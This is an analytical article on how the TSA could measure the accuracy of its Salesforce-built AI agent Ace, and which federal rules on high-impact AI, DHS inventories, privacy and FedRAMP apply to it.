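How many conversations to grade depends on how precise the result has to be. For a random sample of n conversations with an error rate of p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

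1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a sample of 400 conversations with an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400), or about 2.9 percentage points. The TSA could report that Ace makes an error in roughly 7 to 13% of the conversations from which the sample was drawn. The margin would be almost the same if Ace had a million conversations a month, because it depends mainly on the size of the sample.

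Suppose each of the two graders needs five minutes per conversation. At a 10% error rate, the work and the precision would be:

| Conversations graded | Margin of error | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.9 points | 17 hours |
| 400 | 2.9 points | 67 hours |
| 1,600 | 1.5 points | 267 hours |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as much work, so a sample of 400 is a reasonable compromise for a monthly check. It would take one person less than two weeks. But it can't detect small changes. If the error rate fell from 10% one month to 7% the next, the margin of error on that difference would be almost 4 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

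The same test would also give a verified resolution rate, which is missing from Salesforce's announcement. If 360 of the 400 answers were correct and complete, that would be 90% of the conversations Ace didn't transfer. Multiplying by 96% gives a rate of about 86% for all conversations, assuming the 96% is a share of conversations.

A sample of 400 is too small to estimate the rate of rare, serious errors precisely. If graders found two, the best estimate would be 0.5%, or 480 conversations a month, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 1,700. If they found none, the rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 720 serious errors a month, using the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size.

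The TSA could deal with this by grading extra conversations on the subjects where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose 5,000 (an invented number) of the 96,000 conversations are about identification, and graders check 400 of those and find eight serious errors. That is 2%, or about 100 serious errors a month, with a plausible range of roughly 40 to 200. The TSA would have to report this result separately or weight it, because combining the two samples without weighting would make identification look like half of Ace's work.

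A language model could grade all the conversations, and its grades could be checked against the experts' grades on their 400. This would be cheap, but the grader would make many mistakes across 100,000 conversations a month. If Ace's true error rate were 2%, and the grader caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 2% of the good answers, it would flag about 3,600 conversations a month, and more than half would be false alarms. Employees could still use the flags to decide which conversations to review first.

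Random samples also find problems only after travelers have received the answers. Before a rule changes, the TSA could ask Ace a fixed set of questions several times each and confirm that every answer changes on the right day. For the identity check fee, the set would include questions about flights on January 31 and February 1, worded in a few different ways. Running the old questions again would also show whether the update had broken something else.

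Outsiders could run a smaller version of this test without the TSA's help. A journalist could write 100 questions, have a former TSA employee prepare the answers, and send each question to Ace on several days. The results would show which subjects Ace gets wrong and whether it gives different travelers different answers. How often real travelers get a wrong answer would remain unknown, because only the TSA and its contractors can see what travelers ask.

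## Federal rules on testing, privacy and disclosure

Whether the TSA has to test Ace's answers depends mainly on how it classifies the agent. The main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Russell Vought issued it on April 3, 2025, to replace the Biden administration's version. He directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president.

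### The rules for high-impact AI

The strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, health, public safety and access to critical government services.

Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for their decisions in any of 15 categories, such as controlling access to government buildings or judging applications for benefits. An agency can decide that a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact, but an official must document that decision and the agency must publish a summary of it.

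High-impact AI needs seven safeguards. For Ace, they would mean roughly this:

| Safeguard | What the TSA would have to do |
|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Test Ace under realistic conditions and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Document the benefits, costs, data and effects on privacy and civil rights, and have someone outside the project review them |
| Monitoring | Keep testing Ace, and have people review its work periodically |
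| Training | Teach the employees who run Ace how to interpret its output and manage the risks |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable for Ace and, where practicable, add a fail-safe |
| Appeals | Offer a timely human review to people harmed by a decision made with Ace |
| Feedback | Give travelers a way to comment on Ace |

An agency must still test software it buys from a vendor. If the TSA couldn't inspect the language model, it would have to send Ace questions and study the answers, or give Salesforce test questions and get the results. The impact assessment would also have to compare Ace with the TSA's existing service, and Salesforce's announcement had no such comparison.

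Since April 3, 2026, agencies have had to stop using high-impact AI that lacks these safeguards. Pilot programs are exempt only if they are limited in scale and duration, and 100,000 conversations a month seems too many to count as limited. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard after finding in writing that applying it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

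None of the seven safeguards requires an agency to tell people that they are talking to AI. The Biden administration's memo required timely notice when people used a service that relied on AI likely to affect their rights or safety. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), Vought's version also omits an explicit requirement to check whether AI performs worse for some demographic groups. Such a check might show whether a service like Ace gives worse answers to people who write in imperfect English.

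OMB has added to M-25-21 since then but doesn't appear to have replaced it. In December 2025 it issued M-26-04, telling agencies to require truthfulness and political neutrality in their contracts for language models. That memo did not change the definition of high-impact AI, and in October 2026 EconoTimes still described the 2025 definition as current.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the TSA, also has its own AI directive. A revised version took effect in September 2026, the month Salesforce announced Ace. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a rule the department can switch off isn't really a rule. Waivers must still be consistent with law and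 government-wide policy, so in principle DHS can't use them to avoid M-25-21's requirements. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that this limit would mean much in practice.

### Whether Ace is high-impact

The case against classifying Ace as high-impact is that it only explains the rules. Its answers don't bind the officer at the checkpoint. Ace also doesn't identify, search or score anyone, so it doesn't clearly belong in any of the 15 categories.

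The argument for classifying Ace as high-impact AI is that travelers act on what it tells them. A traveler who reads that liquid medicine can't go in a carry-on bag may leave it at home, and the definition of high-impact AI includes effects on health. The definition also refers to "decisions or actions" without specifying whose. If a traveler's own decisions count, Ace's answers will often be the main basis for them.

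Other parts of the memo make that reading less convincing. The list of 15 categories refers to "an agency decision or action", and a footnote about the definition uses similar words. If private decisions counted, an AI search box on a government health website could be high-impact too, which OMB probably didn't intend.

However, Ace does make some choices for the TSA. If it fails to recognize that someone needs help at screening because of a disability, that person may never reach the staff who arrange it. Vought lists cases where AI "silently declines to take an action" among the ways that risk can arise. The argument would be stronger if the TSA let Ace arrange that help or look up why a traveler's PreCheck mark was missing.

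The TSA can probably treat the current version of Ace as not high-impact. It might not have to document its reasons, since Ace seems to fall outside the 15 categories. The memo encourages agencies to keep testing the AI they buy, including in real-world conditions, but doesn't require this for AI that isn't high-impact. The TSA could still apply the safeguards to questions about medicine and disabilities.

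An older law on information quality offers travelers little extra protection. It requires agencies to set quality standards for information they distribute to the public and to let affected people request corrections. OMB's guidelines exclude correspondence with individuals, so they cover the TSA's web page about power banks more clearly than Ace's replies about them.

### What the Homeland Security inventory includes

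Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 19 TSA entries as of January 13, 2025. DHS released its next inventory, which listed more than 200 uses, on January 28, 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that law enforcement was the most common purpose.

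DHS has since updated that inventory. EconoTimes dates the update to June 12, 2026, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* indicates that DHS posted it in July, so June 12 is probably the date of the information, not of its release.

FedScoop's account of the changes doesn't mention Ace, and it is unclear whether the inventory lists it. If it doesn't, that could be because Ace started answering travelers after June 12. But agencies are supposed to list planned uses too, and the TSA was presumably preparing Ace by then. If DHS keeps to the same schedule, it will publish its next full inventory around January 2027, when a missing entry would be much harder to explain.

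The inventory once included AskTSA, a tool the TSA had used since December 2024 to help employees by categorizing questions and summarizing customers' concerns. It was not the assistant that talked to travelers. DHS deleted the entry in the update without giving a reason. It labeled four other tools "retired", so the deletion may mean something other than retirement, such as a merger with another entry. Ace could also have made the tool unnecessary, although there is no direct evidence of that.

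The older assistant for travelers may never have needed an entry. M-25-21 doesn't count software as AI if it follows only rules written by people, and a menu with prepared answers could fit that description.

FedScoop describes Answer Engine, another TSA tool, as a screening tool. It went live on June 11, 2026, and was the only entry that DHS raised to high-impact in the update. Bowman said its use could result in someone being denied travel or detained. DHS described its safeguards but said an appeal process didn't apply. Answer Engine is a much clearer case than Ace because officers who rely on a tool during screening are acting for the agency.

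If the inventory does list Ace, the entry might include nothing about testing, because DHS doesn't have to describe safeguards for AI that it considers lower-risk. Even its entries for high-impact AI can be vague. For Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces or fingerprints, DHS answered a question about monitoring with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." DHS gave no results, according to EconoTimes.

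### Disputes over the inventory

New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) ranked DHS third among federal agencies in adopting AI, behind the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Veterans Affairs. The think tank wanted DHS to keep publishing the inventory after the change of administration because the department uses AI in areas as varied as travel, immigration and disaster response.

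An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, also criticized how DHS classifies the entries, arguing that the department interpreted the Biden-era term "rights-impacting" too narrowly. DHS had excluded some tools because a person reviewed their output, although people tend to defer to automated results. It had also excluded a language model that helped train refugee officers.

The refugee training tool is relevant to Ace because it only informed people, who then made the decisions. Anyone who thinks DHS should have counted the tool has a similar reason to count Ace, though Ace's answers usually affect a traveler much less than a refugee officer's decision affects an applicant.

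Eric Hysen, DHS's chief AI officer under President Biden, gave a more favorable account of the department's reviews. He wrote that he had "reviewed and approved each use case" against the required practices, including tests in real-world conditions. FedScoop reported that he hadn't needed to issue any waivers and that OMB had granted five short extensions. His review was also internal, and it predates Ace.

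The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has checked the inventory several times. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the two cybersecurity entries in the DHS inventory and found that one wasn't AI. DHS had reviewed entries before publishing them but hadn't confirmed that they were AI.

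DHS has since corrected this. In October 2024, it made an inventory manager in each of its agencies responsible for the accuracy of the entries, with a second review by headquarters. GAO then closed its recommendation. In February 2026, GAO found that the new inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes.

Even with these corrections, the inventory may still be incomplete. EconoTimes also reported that the department's inspector general had found 66 uses in DHS's internal inventory that the department had left out of the public one without a formal justification. In October 2026, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that the department still fell short of even the current administration's minimal standards. It focused mainly on immigration enforcement, where secrecy can do far more harm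 than it would for a packing assistant.

### A medical condition and a Known Traveler Number

A traveler might tell Ace that she wears an insulin pump and that PreCheck is missing from her boarding pass. She might include her Known Traveler Number, which members of PreCheck and similar programs enter when they book flights. Ace doesn't need the number to explain screening with a pump, and it probably can't look up her membership. But her message would link a medical condition to an official identifier and, if she sent it by text, to her phone number.

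The medical privacy law HIPAA generally wouldn't protect her message to the TSA, because it covers health care providers, insurers and companies that work for them.

The E-Government Act of 2002 generally requires an agency to publish a privacy impact assessment before it uses new technology to collect identifiable information from the public. In the assessment, the agency explains what it collects, why, and who can see it. It is unclear whether the TSA wrote one for Ace or relied on an older one for its contact services. An older assessment might not cover what happens when a language model processes travelers' messages.

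The Privacy Act of 1974 may apply too, depending on how the TSA looks up its records. If employees look up conversations by name, phone number or Known Traveler Number, the agency must publish a notice describing the records and how it may share them. It generally doesn't have to if they can search only by date or a random case number. The act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so it doesn't cover many of the people who ask the TSA questions.

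The retention rule for Ace's conversations is also unclear. Under the National Archives' general schedule, agencies can destroy customer service records one year after resolving the matter, or keep them longer if needed. The TSA may use that schedule or its own. Deleting conversations quickly would protect the traveler with the pump, but it would also prevent the TSA from using them in the accuracy tests described earlier.

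If she texted AskTSA, its text-messaging terms would apply. The version online in April 2025, before Ace, mostly covered practical matters such as message charges. Texting "STOP" ends the messages, but the terms included no commitment to delete earlier ones. They referred people with privacy questions to the agency's general privacy policy and didn't cover AI, how long the TSA keeps messages, or whether anyone can use them to train models. If Ace runs in a chat window on the TSA's website, different terms may apply.

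Federal policy discourages vendors from training on these messages. Vought recommends that contracts bar vendors from using an agency's data to improve their commercial products without the agency's express permission. A companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, is stricter. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*, contracts must permanently prohibit vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's nonpublic data unless the agency explicitly consents.

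That rule applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about the end of September 2025. The TSA's $15.6 million order for Salesforce licenses began on September 19, so the rule may not apply to it. The order ended in August 2026, and whatever replaced it should be covered. Salesforce also says its agreements prevent outside model developers from keeping customers' data or training on it. The TSA's contract terms for Ace aren't public.

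The TSA can use the conversations to improve Ace even without training a model. An employee might read a sample, notice that many people ask about insulin pumps, and rewrite the guidance. The employee doesn't need anyone's Known Traveler Number to do this, so the software could hide those numbers before employees see them. Medical details are harder to hide because people describe them in many ways and Ace's answer often depends on them.

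Some travelers will also worry about who else in DHS can see their messages. *How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* (Figueroa, 2026) describes an agreement between the TSA and Immigration and Customs Enforcement that expanded how the government can use passenger data. The agreement concerns screening data, and there is no evidence that it covers conversations with Ace. Still, the revised DHS directive has weakened one internal check. According to Wilkinson, the department's privacy officer used to have to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now only has to ensure that it "complies" with them.

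### What FedRAMP High covers

Salesforce announced in June 2025 that Agentforce had received FedRAMP High authorization. High was the strictest of FedRAMP's three main levels, intended for systems where a breach or failure could cause severe harm. It has about 400 security requirements, including encryption, access limits, activity logs, backups and plans for responding to an attack. An independent assessor checks them, and the vendor has to keep monitoring the service afterward. Agencies can build on FedRAMP's security review when they do their own.

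FedRAMP has begun to certify services by class under a faster process called 20x. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity was the first to complete the full process in Class C, the closest equivalent to the old "moderate" level.

For the traveler with the insulin pump, FedRAMP High makes it less likely that an intruder will read or alter her message. It doesn't prevent an authorized employee from reading the message or determine how long the TSA keeps it. The agency must also approve the security of its own setup, because a secure platform can still leak data if too many people have access.

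FedRAMP doesn't measure whether an AI agent's answers are correct. Its reviewers consider "integrity", which in computer security means that nobody has improperly changed the data. An outdated page on the identity check fee could be encrypted and backed up in the TSA's database, and Ace could still use it to give a traveler the wrong price.
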